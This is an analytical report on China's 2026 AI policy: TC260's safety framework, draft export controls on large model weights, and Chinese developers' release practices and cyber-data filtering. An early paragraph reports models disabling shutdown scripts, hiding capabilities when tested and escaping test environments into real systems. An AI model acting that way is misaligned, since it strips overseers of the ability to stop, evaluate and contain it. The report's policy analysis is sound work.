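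The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026) compares open and closed models directly. According to TC260, the vendor of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, so the rules are opaque, outsiders find them hard to audit, users cannot adjust them, and the safeguards handle context poorly. With an open model, people may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. TC260 lists all of these as ways safety mechanisms can be unreliable. It lists more separate faults for closed models and does not call open models more dangerous.

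On loss of control, the new version describes events that have reportedly already happened. TC260 describes models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and models that noticed they were being tested and hid what they could do. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and got into real outside systems. It names no company, but the last case closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. TC260 also sees signs that AI is starting to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and it wants people to watch whether the speed and direction of AI's development go beyond human control.

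TC260 still calls innovation the first priority, and it counts other countries' export controls among AI's security risks because they can cut off chips and software. Several of its phrases on control come almost word for word from Xi's July speech, which shows that the drafters took the security half of the speech seriously, not just the half that newspapers emphasized.

China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) presents the framework as a Chinese government document, which makes it sound more binding than it is. Zhao points out that TC260 asks developers to check safety during training, but that the framework gives no independent evaluator a legal right to observe these checks.

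### Draft standards for releasing and reusing models

Two further steps in 2026 concern open models more directly. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that "the standards body" began drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them. The ministry published an eight-point action plan on the day of Xi's speech, and the link to compliance may come from that plan. "Compliance" could mean anything from respecting a licence to passing a security check before publication. The first would be easy for a developer, but the second might be a heavy burden.

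A standard on releasing open models would cover developers who publish weights but run no service, which is where the 2023 Measures are weakest. Its effect would depend on whether it is mandatory, since a company could ignore guidance and still publish whatever it likes. China is working on both guidance and a mandatory standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision). TC260 published a guide to the secure use of agents in July and put another, on developing them, out for comment on 18 September. Zhao notes that neither is a mandatory standard. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has begun drafting a compulsory standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, says would be the first in the world.

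### Replies to the American calls for a slowdown

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for American laboratories to pace the development of frontier models and to let outside evaluators work inside them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for moderation. Chinese state media responded with suspicion. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Global Times called the idea a "Cold War playbook" and China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Zhao attributes part of the hostility to Amodei's proposals in the same essay to block chip sales to China and restrict unauthorised distillation, which could lead a Chinese reader to see the whole plan as an attempt to stay ahead.

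The Foreign Ministry's first response, on 14 September, was nearly as sharp, with spokesman Guo Jiakun saying that fearmongering and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes his fuller response a day later. He urged countries to strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI does not get out of control, pointed to TC260's new framework, and said that no single country or company could solve the problem alone. He wanted the United Nations to play the main role.

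Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium described the Chinese position on the Trivium China Podcast as a rejection of a coordinated slowdown. Zhao thinks the spokesman objected to how Americans had framed the matter and took no position on any particular mechanism. Guo's quoted words fit Zhao's reading better because they do not deal with pacing. But the record supports well Schaefer's separate point that Beijing takes AI risk seriously and will not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

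China's security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote on 13 September that the most advanced American models could seriously endanger the country's vital information systems, according to Outlook India. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, both closed models. Chinese developers promote open weights partly because security teams can inspect and modify them for defence. An American negotiator who presented open weights as the main danger would have to answer people in Beijing who see them partly as a defence.

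### The reports of summer 2026

On 7 July, before Xi praised open source, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met over the past month with leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times carried the report as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*.

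Reuters relied on three unnamed people who knew of the discussions. Two said the limits under discussion covered both open and closed models. Two also said that officials were still discussing the scope and might apply the limits only to future models. One person said officials wanted to make leaks of AI technology a national security offence, and one said they wanted to restrict who may fund AI start-ups. The two ministries and the three companies did not respond, and Reuters could not establish when or whether the restrictions would take effect.

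The Financial Times reported similar consultations on 21 July, as Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) notes. The Commerce Ministry's October draft confirmed that the ministry had been working on export limits for advanced models, so the reporting on the meetings looks sound.

Reuters did not report a decision to keep the best models closed, though some later accounts imply one. MacCarthy wrote a week later that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the options at the ministry's meetings went as far as barring public release. Reuters instead attributes that option to a round table of legal experts held in May by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal. Other early coverage, such as Shen (2026) in the South China Morning Post, relied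 on outside researchers, who warned that restrictions might come.

According to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed dividing open-source technology into three tiers. Developers of basic technology would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle keep core technology that affects national security closed, or open it only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

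By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the tiers to a general audience. Cheung and Wang conclude that Beijing is converging on such a system, but concede that scholars and Party media were still only discussing it.

Effectively limiting foreign access to an open-weight model means not releasing its weights publicly, because anyone in China who has the file can send it abroad. With a closed model, a company can refuse foreign customers and still serve Chinese ones.

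### Has Beijing made up its mind?

Many commentators took the Shanghai speech as a commitment to openness. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported a vow to challenge American dominance by releasing open-source models, and Homeland Security Newswire wrote that Xi had encouraged open source "without conditions". Their reading gained some support ten days after the speech, when Moonshot published Kimi K3's full weights. The government did not stop the release, although the ministry's meetings had already taken place.

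Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. He points out that Xi paired the two in the speech, and that the Chinese government has long insisted on both development and security, even where it knows they conflict. The 2023 rules commit the state to equal emphasis on development and security. An earlier paper Webster co-wrote, *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), took a similar view, finding that state support for open weights had been substantial but might not continue.

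"Without conditions" is hard to reconcile with a speech that moved straight from open source to control. The better case for lasting openness rests on China's interests. The Strategist reports Sheehan's view that open source brings the Communist Party too many political advantages to give up. Cheung and Wang add a security motive, which is that Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces with access to the weights can run a model offline on secret data and cannot be cut off by a supplier. But a developer could give those users the weights without publishing them to the world. The political advantages Sheehan describes do depend on publication, though publishing older or smaller models might secure many of them. Webster's reading of the texts is more convincing, because none of the official statements quoted here promises that the strongest models will stay open.

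He also considers what might lead officials to control open models. He thinks a revolt organised with them is unlikely because Chinese platforms check identities and monitor posts, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He finds cyberattacks a more plausible reason, but expects officials to ask whether any attacker has the skill, computing power and motive to hurt China and lacks only a better model. A laboratory demonstration that AI can help create a new pathogen might also alarm them, but they could respond by filtering training data instead of banning releases. Because Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly six months, officials may expect problems to appear in the US first, giving them time to react.

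Schaefer, too, thinks only a major security incident could reverse the policy. Judging by how China handled COVID-19, she thinks Beijing would close itself off rather than share what had happened. The United States might then learn of the change because new Chinese models had stopped appearing on Hugging Face, before it heard anything through the incident channel.

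## China's draft export controls on AI models

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a proposal to add the core technology of the largest Chinese AI models to the export catalogue. Developers would then need a licence to send the weights of those models abroad. The Commerce Ministry also promised to license open-source releases automatically. A developer could therefore still release a very large model openly, but would need ordinary approval to sell the same weights to a foreign customer such as a bank.

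The ministries accepted comments on this draft until 15 November. The other part of the announcement, a requirement to register certain exports in advance, took effect immediately.

### What the ministries want to list

CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), an English translation from Georgetown University, lists some technologies as banned and many more as restricted. Technology outside the catalogue can leave the country freely, but the exporter has to record the contract with the authorities.

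Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Of the AI technologies, six would be banned from export and 17 restricted, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The bans include AI for network attacks, AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it, and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems. They also include models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law.

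The restricted entries cover the core technology of large models, AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, and agents above certain skill levels. The ministries propose to assess agents by the depth of the tasks they can carry out, how often they succeed, and how well they can operate other software. ChinaTalk (2026) also found entries on AI chip design, memory chips, computing clusters, detectors of AI-generated text and images, and China's minority languages, the last of which it found surprising.

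It is unclear how a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills would be classified, because a good coding model can write malicious software even if nobody built it for that purpose. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies to check what a product can do as well as what they designed it for, and not to rely on its name. The classification matters for open release because an automatic licence is available only for restricted technology. If officials placed a model under the malicious-code ban, its developer could not apply for any licence.

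### Size, computing and rank

A large model's core technology would go on the restricted list if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least two trillion parameters, or has a capability at the "global leading level". "Core technology" covers the weights and also things that developers tend to keep private even when they publish weights, such as source code, architecture design, important checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and methods for making training and use more efficient.

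The draft uses the same computing threshold as the 2023 US executive order on AI. ChinaTalk points out that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also uses it, and the Commerce Ministry said it had consulted international practice. No Chinese model would currently meet the threshold, since the largest Chinese training runs reach only about a fifth of it.

ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, names four existing models that the size threshold covers: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Meituan have not gone above two trillion parameters, but ChinaTalk expects their next models to do so. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters, The Straits Times reported.

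A model can be far over one threshold and far under the other because of a design called mixture of experts. The developer divides the model into many parts, and only a few of them work on any given piece of text. Total parameters measure the whole model, while the cost of training depends mostly on the active ones. A common estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to adjust the weights afterwards.

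Suppose Lantern, the invented developer from the earlier example, trains a model with 2.2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, on 30 trillion tokens. The training takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 9 percent of the computing threshold. Lantern would need about 333 trillion tokens to reach that threshold with the same design. The weights would need a licence anyway, because the model has more than two trillion parameters. If all the parameters were active, training on the same data would take about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model would exceed both thresholds.

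Chinese laboratories are short of chips and often choose mixture-of-experts designs, so a limit on computing alone would have missed their strongest models for some time. This is probably why the ministries did not copy the American limit. However, developers can stay under a size limit by making their models slightly smaller, as Lantern could by building its next model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

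It might still meet the third test. The ministries define the global leading level as ranking in the world's top ten, and ChinaTalk quotes the measures they would accept: overall performance, specialised abilities, how often customers worldwide call the model, safety, training efficiency "or others". The ministries do not name a ranking organisation, and existing rankings often differ. A cheap, popular model could qualify through usage alone, even if several better models did not qualify.

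Rank also changes over time. A developer could finish negotiating a foreign sale while its model ranked twelfth, then need a licence because two competitors had dropped out. More often, a model would fall in rank as new ones overtook it. The Commerce Ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, but the size and computing thresholds are fixed until someone revises them.

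### Models trained on sensitive data

Two more entries apply to models of any size, based on their training data. A model trained on core data would be banned from export, and one trained on "important data" would need a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses that these controls would apply even if the data itself stays in China. If a company trains a model on restricted geological surveys in Chengdu and sends only the weights to a mining firm in Chile, the weights could still be a controlled export.

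There are two exceptions for important data. The first covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. The second applies when important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, the data has not substantially improved the model's ability to do core research in the field concerned, the developer has taken the necessary safety measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its output.

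If regulators count by tokens, 0.1 percent of Lantern's 30 trillion tokens would be 30 billion. That is a lot of text, so the further conditions matter more than the percentage suggests. They are also harder to prove. Lantern could count its tokens but would struggle to show that a few billion of them had not made the model noticeably better at designing turbines. Meeting all the conditions would exempt the model only from the data entry, and at 2.2 trillion parameters it would still need a licence because of its size.

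The Straits Times wrote that the size threshold applies only to models also trained on important data, which would make the control much narrower. ChinaTalk and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, both working from the Chinese text, treat size and data as separate grounds for control. Their reading is more convincing, because the law firm explains that a model exempt under the data entry can still come under the entry for core technology.

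### One model and four routes abroad

The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said the controls would depend mainly on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it, in answers that the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) reprinted in full. If Lantern's model contains no sensitive data and falls under no ban, its treatment would therefore depend on how foreigners use it.

| Route abroad | Technology export? | Licence under the draft | Registration now |
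|---|---|---|---|
| API access from servers in China | No | None | Apparently none |
| Weights licensed to one foreign customer | Yes | Ordinary licence | Required |
| Open release | Yes, until the weights are public | Automatic licence | Unclear |
| Hosting on foreign servers | Yes | Automatic on Lantern's own cloud, probably ordinary elsewhere | Depends on who receives the weights |

A Brazilian insurer with API access uses the model on Lantern's computers in China. The ministry excludes this access from the controls, along with apps, websites and software subscriptions. It also excludes "lightweight" versions that run on a customer's phone or laptop, though Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns that the ministry has not defined how light they must be. The spokesperson applied the exclusion to restricted models and did not extend it to models on the banned list.

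If Lantern instead sends the insurer a copy of the weights to run in São Paulo, it needs an ordinary licence. This applies even though Lantern still owns the intellectual property, because the insurer can now use the technology without Lantern.

An open release also counts as an export, but the ministry promises to license it automatically. Once the weights are public, the catalogue no longer covers them, so anyone can pass on a copy without permission. Kimi K3 is already outside the catalogue because Moonshot released it before the draft came out. The catalogue does cover Moonshot's unpublished training code and the weights of any successor above two trillion parameters.

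Hosting is the most complicated route. If Lantern copies the model to its own data centre abroad to give Brazilian customers faster service, it has exported the technology, even though no other company has received it. The ministry would grant an automatic licence for a company's own overseas cloud "and other" cases where the risk is fairly easy to control. Servers rented from Amazon may or may not qualify. This matters to developers that reach foreign customers through American cloud companies, as Z.ai does.

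These rules would make it easier for Lantern to publish its model's weights than to supply the model to one insurer in Brazil. Supplying the insurer takes an ordinary licence, which the ministry could refuse, while publishing takes only an automatic one, after which the insurer could download the model itself. Lantern would lose the exclusive sale and its competitors would get the model for free, so few companies would publish a valuable model just to avoid needing an ordinary licence. But a company that already planned to publish would have little reason to stop.

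### The duty to register

Exporters must keep registering until the revised catalogue takes effect. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists four situations in which a company must register before exporting one of the 40 technologies:

1. It transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
2. It licenses Chinese technology for use abroad.
3. A foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of the Chinese technology.
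4. The ministry specifically tells it to register.

The exporting company has to give details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October are also covered. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and wrongly deciding that it isn't could be expensive later.

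Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to confuse registration with a licence. The ministry says it wants to know what companies are exporting and to prevent possible risks. ChinaTalk found no precedent for a registration requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks officials are collecting data before they settle the final rules.

The third situation resembles Meta's attempt to buy Manus, which the authorities undid through an investment review. Under the final catalogue, officials could treat a similar purchase as an export that needs a licence. ChinaTalk argues that moving the company to Singapore first would no longer help.

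It is less certain whether an open release has to be registered. Publishing weights under a licence that foreigners can accept looks like licensing technology for use abroad, but there is no particular recipient and no price. ChinaTalk notes that the form has a space for exports made without a contract, and thinks it may be meant for open-source releases and code sharing within a corporate group. If so, the ministry would learn of a large release before the public did.

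No developer is publicly known to have registered. Developers submit the forms through the ministry's online system, and neither the ministry's answers nor published descriptions of the procedure mention a public register. A registered company would have little to gain by announcing it, since that would tell competitors about an unfinished sale.

### After the comment period

There is no confirmed report that the ministries have published a final catalogue since comments closed on 15 November. On 17 November, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the entries as a draft, but its article relies on documents from 17 October or earlier, so it is weak evidence of their status in November. The promises of automatic licences may also have changed since those documents. The firm advises companies not to treat these promises as exemptions until the final text and its procedures are in force.

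The Commerce Ministry published a draft of the previous large revision in late 2022 and the final catalogue on 21 December 2023. The final catalogue had 134 entries, down from 164, and took effect the same day. Duan, Lu and colleagues (2024), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, record in *因时而变* that the ministry narrowed or clarified some of the new entries on frontier technology after hearing from industry. If officials follow the same course this time, AI developers may wait about a year for a final version, which may have some looser wording but give them no time to adjust.

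The controls would not apply to weights that are already public, so ChinaTalk expects companies to rush to release models above the thresholds before the rule becomes final. This could speed up the spread of large models for a few months.

### Does the draft restrict open release or protect it?

A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the draft's automatic licence is meant to support an open-source innovation ecosystem, and that most AI technology could still leave China freely. The state newspaper Global Times put "encourage open-source" in its headline.

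Before the October draft, officials could already stop a release by informal pressure, and no public rule specified which models they might object to. The draft would give developers numbers to check their models against and a written promise that open releases would be allowed. Its treatment of open release is also near the lighter end of the ideas circulating that summer, which Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) described as ranging from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

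The Straits Times was more pessimistic. It expected the restrictions on very large models to slow development, because laboratories keep training bigger ones, and to add uncertainty to an industry already under strict content controls. This worry seems best founded for companies that sell weights privately or rent foreign servers, while companies that publish their weights might only have to file a form at first.

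Exporters would still need a licence, even though it is automatic, and the ministry's wording leaves it some discretion. In Chinese, the spokesperson said the measures would "basically" allow exports to go ahead as soon as a company reports them. The English version in Global Times left out "basically". An official who wanted to hold up a troubling model could cite that word, and the ministry has not explained when it would delay an export.

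The meaning of "open source" is also unsettled. A strict definition would deny the automatic licence to developers that publish weights without their data and code, as Moonshot and DeepSeek do. That would be strange, given how loosely Chinese officials use the term, but the final rules will have to define what qualifies. They might also have to cover developers that forbid commercial use of their weights or let only approved users download them.

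So the draft would have little effect on open release at first. Its larger effect would be to require a state permit to publish the biggest models. To stop such releases later, the ministry could take open release off the list of cases that qualify for automatic approval, without a new law or even a new entry in the catalogue.

### The ministry's reasons and other people's

The ministry's spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. The ministry said the AI entries were meant to encourage openness and keep the technology safe and controllable. The spokesperson warned that AI able to generate malicious code on its own could attack critical infrastructure, defence companies and core government systems, and would endanger China and everyone else if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained it.

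Fear of misuse is a good explanation for the draft's bans on attack tools but a poor one for its thresholds for large models. None of the three thresholds measures danger directly, and a model could qualify by ranking in the world's top ten for safety. The draft also controls the sale of weights to one foreign company more strictly than their release to everyone, which would be an unlikely choice if the main aim were to keep dangerous models from criminals.

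The aim of keeping valuable technology at home fits more of the text. A top-ten place identifies a model that foreigners would want to copy or buy. The ministry's promise to drop outdated technologies makes sense if the aim is to protect a lead, but less sense if it is to prevent cyberattacks, because an old model that can help with an attack remains useful to the attacker. The same announcement also covers perovskite solar cells and polysilicon plants that make at least 30,000 tonnes a year. The ministry cites sensitive uses of solar technology, such as in space and defence, but commercial advantage is a simpler explanation for the polysilicon threshold, since a factory's size is a poor indicator of military risk.

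Publishing weights gives away a good deal of technology, so the automatic licence for open release seems to contradict this motive too. But developers keep much of what made the model possible, including training methods and unpublished checkpoints, which the draft covers as well. Beijing also gains influence and users from open models, and the draft lets it keep those benefits while monitoring private deals, foreign takeovers and the movement of know-how.

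UDN gave a third explanation in its headline, that China was retaliating against American limits on AI chips. The article reports the ministry's denial and gives no evidence of retaliation. The draft would be weak retaliation, because American customers could still use Chinese models through an API or download the open ones.

American policy may have set an example, however. In July, UDN's sister paper World Journal, relaying Reuters, described Beijing as following the United States in treating advanced AI as a strategic resource. Washington had Anthropic suspend Fable and Mythos in June because the company could not immediately verify users' nationality. Afterwards, only some trusted American institutions could use Mythos. People who knew of the Chinese discussions told Reuters that officials were worried about Mythos' ability to find software flaws and that China wanted strong security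 models of its own. Restricting the export of AI that finds vulnerabilities would be consistent with that worry.

The last rival explanation is that Beijing drafted the controls to strengthen its bargaining position. ChinaTalk calls the catalogue a "toolbox of weaponizable dependencies", which in recent years has mainly meant technologies for rare earths, magnets and batteries. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that Beijing was signalling it would not stand still just because relations with the West had steadied. The comment period ended four days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, so Chinese negotiators could offer to soften the draft.

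Export controls would be a weaker tool for AI models than they are for magnets. A factory that runs out of magnets has to stop, but a company with a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 can keep running it. China could withhold only future models, and customers would have time to look for others. The draft probably gave Beijing a little bargaining strength, and more in solar technology, but that alone is not a good reason to write such detailed rules on training data and checkpoints.

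### Could the talks have led to it?

Attributing the draft controls to the talks would first require evidence that the matter came up there, and no public record shows that the Americans asked for limits on exports of model weights. In the ministry's answers, the spokesperson said that China favoured AI dialogue and cooperation with other countries to deal jointly with the spread of the technology and the risk of losing control of it. That answer does not mention the United States or the dialogue set up in September. The spokesperson then turned to the Global South and promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which suggests that the ministry had those countries in mind at least as much as the United States.

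The September dialogue came too late to have started the work, because the Commerce Ministry had begun meeting with developers by June. The May summit in Beijing could in principle have prompted those meetings, but the court tribunal's round table, where legal experts were already discussing which models should stay closed, also took place in May.

The content fits American concerns in one respect, because the spokesperson warned about non-state actors, and American media had reported that misuse of open-source tools by such actors was on the agenda in May. This is the best evidence that the talks had some influence, but it is not very strong. Governments everywhere worry about criminals and terrorists, and the spokesperson wanted to protect Chinese systems. The remedy would also have disappointed an American official worried about open-source tools, because the ministry promised to automatically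 approve open release, the only route by which anyone can get the full weights. The draft also would not require developers to test models before release, a subject Bessent later raised in public.

The domestic explanations also do better on the fourth test. Protecting a technological lead explains the ranking, the private training methods and the solar entries, and worries about cyberattacks explain most of the known bans. The talks don't explain any details that these motives don't.

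The changes between summer and October also suggest that American pressure did not shape the draft. In July officials were still considering limits on foreign access to both open and closed models, but by October they had settled on an automatic licence for open release. American pressure should have made open release harder. The ministry says it listened to the main companies before publishing, and they had obvious reasons to ask for this change.

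The final catalogue could change this assessment. If the ministries limited the automatic licence to models that had passed the safety tests American and Chinese officials had been discussing, the aim of protecting Chinese technology would not explain that condition, and the case that the talks influenced the controls would be much stronger.

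## What Chinese developers release and withhold

Chinese companies were still publishing very large models in November 2026, weeks after the Commerce Ministry proposed requiring licenses to export them. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November. Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November without releasing the weights, but it had sold most of its largest models that way since 2024, so revenue explains the decision better than diplomacy. A newer change is that Moonshot and Tencent left material about hacking out of their models' training data. Their reasons are much harder to tell than Alibaba's.

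### Releases since January 2025

Developers of the largest models now tend to sell access first and publish the weights later. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was open from its launch in July 2025, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. A year later, the company sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before anyone could download it. The British and American government testers' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 16 July as the launch date. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded that the weights, a 1.56-terabyte download, arrived on 27 July.

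| Model | Service launched | Weights published | Terms and safety steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | January 2025 | Free to download |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | April 2026 | Free to download |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | No | API and chat app only |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | No | API and chat app only |
| Alibaba Qwen3.6-Plus | About 1 April 2026 | No | API only |
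| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | 13 August 2026 (10 days later) | Alibaba's own licence; text-only version |
| Alibaba Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | No; smaller models promised | API only; "upgraded" security measures |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | 11 July 2025 | MIT licence with a naming condition |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 (11 days later) | Moonshot's own licence |
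| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 (12 days later) | Cyber material removed from training |
| Z.ai GLM-5-Turbo | Spring 2026 | No | Hosted service only |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | August 2026 or earlier | August 2026 | Security reviews before publication |
| Tencent Hy4 | 4 November 2026 | Promised for later | Cyber training limited to defence; safety report promised |
| MiniMax H3 (video) | August 2026 or earlier | By 13 August 2026 | Some features kept for the cloud |

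The wait helps a company's sales. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* points out that interest in K3 brought Moonshot paying customers while the model was available only through the company's own app and API. Moonshot had reached 300 million dollars in annual recurring revenue that June and hoped to go public within as little as six months. The wait also gives testers time to examine a model, as the British and American institutes did with K3. A delay of ten or twelve days serves both purposes, so it isn't good evidence that a company has adopted a safety policy.

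The licences have become stricter too. Alibaba published many earlier Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few conditions. Wallstreetcn's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* describes the new terms for Qwen3.8. Users may still copy, modify, host and sell the model, but a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. A company that rents out models or sells AI work assistants needs Alibaba's permission if its corporate group earned more than $50 million over twelve months. Kimi K3's licence is similar, with different thresholds.

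These conditions target big cloud companies. The full version of Qwen3.8 needs at least two servers with Nvidia's or AMD's best chips, and Alibaba wants either to rent out access to the model itself or to have a say in who else does. The licence would not stop a criminal who has a copy of the model from using it.

Alibaba also withholds some features from the downloadable Qwen3.8, which handles only text. The paid version accepts images too and has built-in tools. Wallstreetcn calls this a common arrangement and gives MiniMax's H3 video model as another example. A model marked "Published" in the table can therefore lack features that paying customers get.

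### Cutting back on hacking skills

In late November Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that leading Chinese developers were releasing models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, following the government's proposal to ban exports of such technology. Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before launching it, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba had released its flagship model without the weights. Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems, presumably so they could fix them before attackers had the model.

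The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot has confirmed removing cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward when it succeeds. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without these precautions.

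But Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that the previous Kimi model had scored only 33. The score rose by 48 points with filtering and would have risen by 57.5 without it, so filtering removed about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot says better coding data improved the model's hacking along with everything else. Nobody outside the company has verified these scores, but the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis also ranked K3.1 Pro highest among open-weight models on its own cyber tests. It added that the model, unlike Qwen, refused no questions on safety grounds.

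Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit rises whenever anyone builds a better closed model. Colville reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored only three points higher than K3.1 Pro on an important cyber test, so Moonshot could meet this aim and still release weights with cyber abilities close to those of a model that Anthropic restricts. Moonshot also makes the common argument that open models help defenders, including with old systems that get little attention.

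Tencent made a similar announcement on 4 November. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company trained Hy4 to find and help fix software flaws but excluded material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and probing them for weaknesses. Tencent's own security staff found no sign that the model made break-ins easier, and in its tests Tencent found no meaningful help with harmful biological experiments. Outsiders can't check much of this until Tencent publishes the weights and the safety report it promised, and there is no confirmation that it has.

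The other two cases are less well documented. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* mentions upgraded security measures in Qwen4-Max without describing them, and reports no explanation from Alibaba for withholding the weights. Ding and Anderson do not describe what Z.ai's reviews covered or which organisations it warned. DeepSeek may follow the others. Colville reports that one of its researchers said at a conference in Wuzhen in early November that the company was exploring limits on some capabilities.

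Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing such material balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot eliminate the risk. Moonshot's numbers support the claim about remaining risk more clearly than the claim about cost and effectiveness.

### Alibaba's closed flagships are older than the talks

Alibaba did not normally publish its largest models, which makes Qwen4-Max much weaker evidence of government pressure. Wallstreetcn traces the company's separate line of closed models to 2024, when Qwen described its first generation as including a large open model and a large closed one. A later model, Qwen-Max-0428, was available only through Alibaba's chat service and API. If the number in its name is a date, as it appears to be, Alibaba was withholding the weights of its best model two weeks before American and Chinese officials first met on AI in Geneva.

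The practice continued through 2025, when Alibaba kept Qwen2.5-Max closed. Qwen3-Max was also closed and had more than a trillion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*. Alibaba's launch post for Qwen3-Max, Qwen (2025), shows developers how to call the model through the company's API. In 2026 Alibaba also withheld Qwen3.6-Plus and, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, Qwen3.7-Max.

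Some accounts date the change later than Wallstreetcn does. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) calls Qwen3-Max the first major closed model, and Webster's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, published in the newsletter Transpacifica, puts the first closed flagship shortly before April 2026. Wallstreetcn is more convincing because it names the earlier models and explains how Alibaba sold them. Even if Jordamøn's date is right, the closures began a year before the two governments set up their dialogue.

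Alibaba had clear financial reasons to withhold weights. It wants 100 billion dollars in annual cloud revenue within five years, Jordamøn reports, and has pledged 53 billion dollars for AI infrastructure over three years. Customers have to pay Alibaba to use a closed Qwen model, but if they download an open one, they may pay Amazon instead, or nobody. Alibaba also stopped publishing the weights of its newer image and video generators. These are of little use for hacking, and a sales motive explains the decision well.

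ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, from April 2026, makes the same argument about the whole industry. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese state had only begun to fund the laboratories. Z.ai, which was known for its open models, made GLM-5-Turbo closed source that spring.

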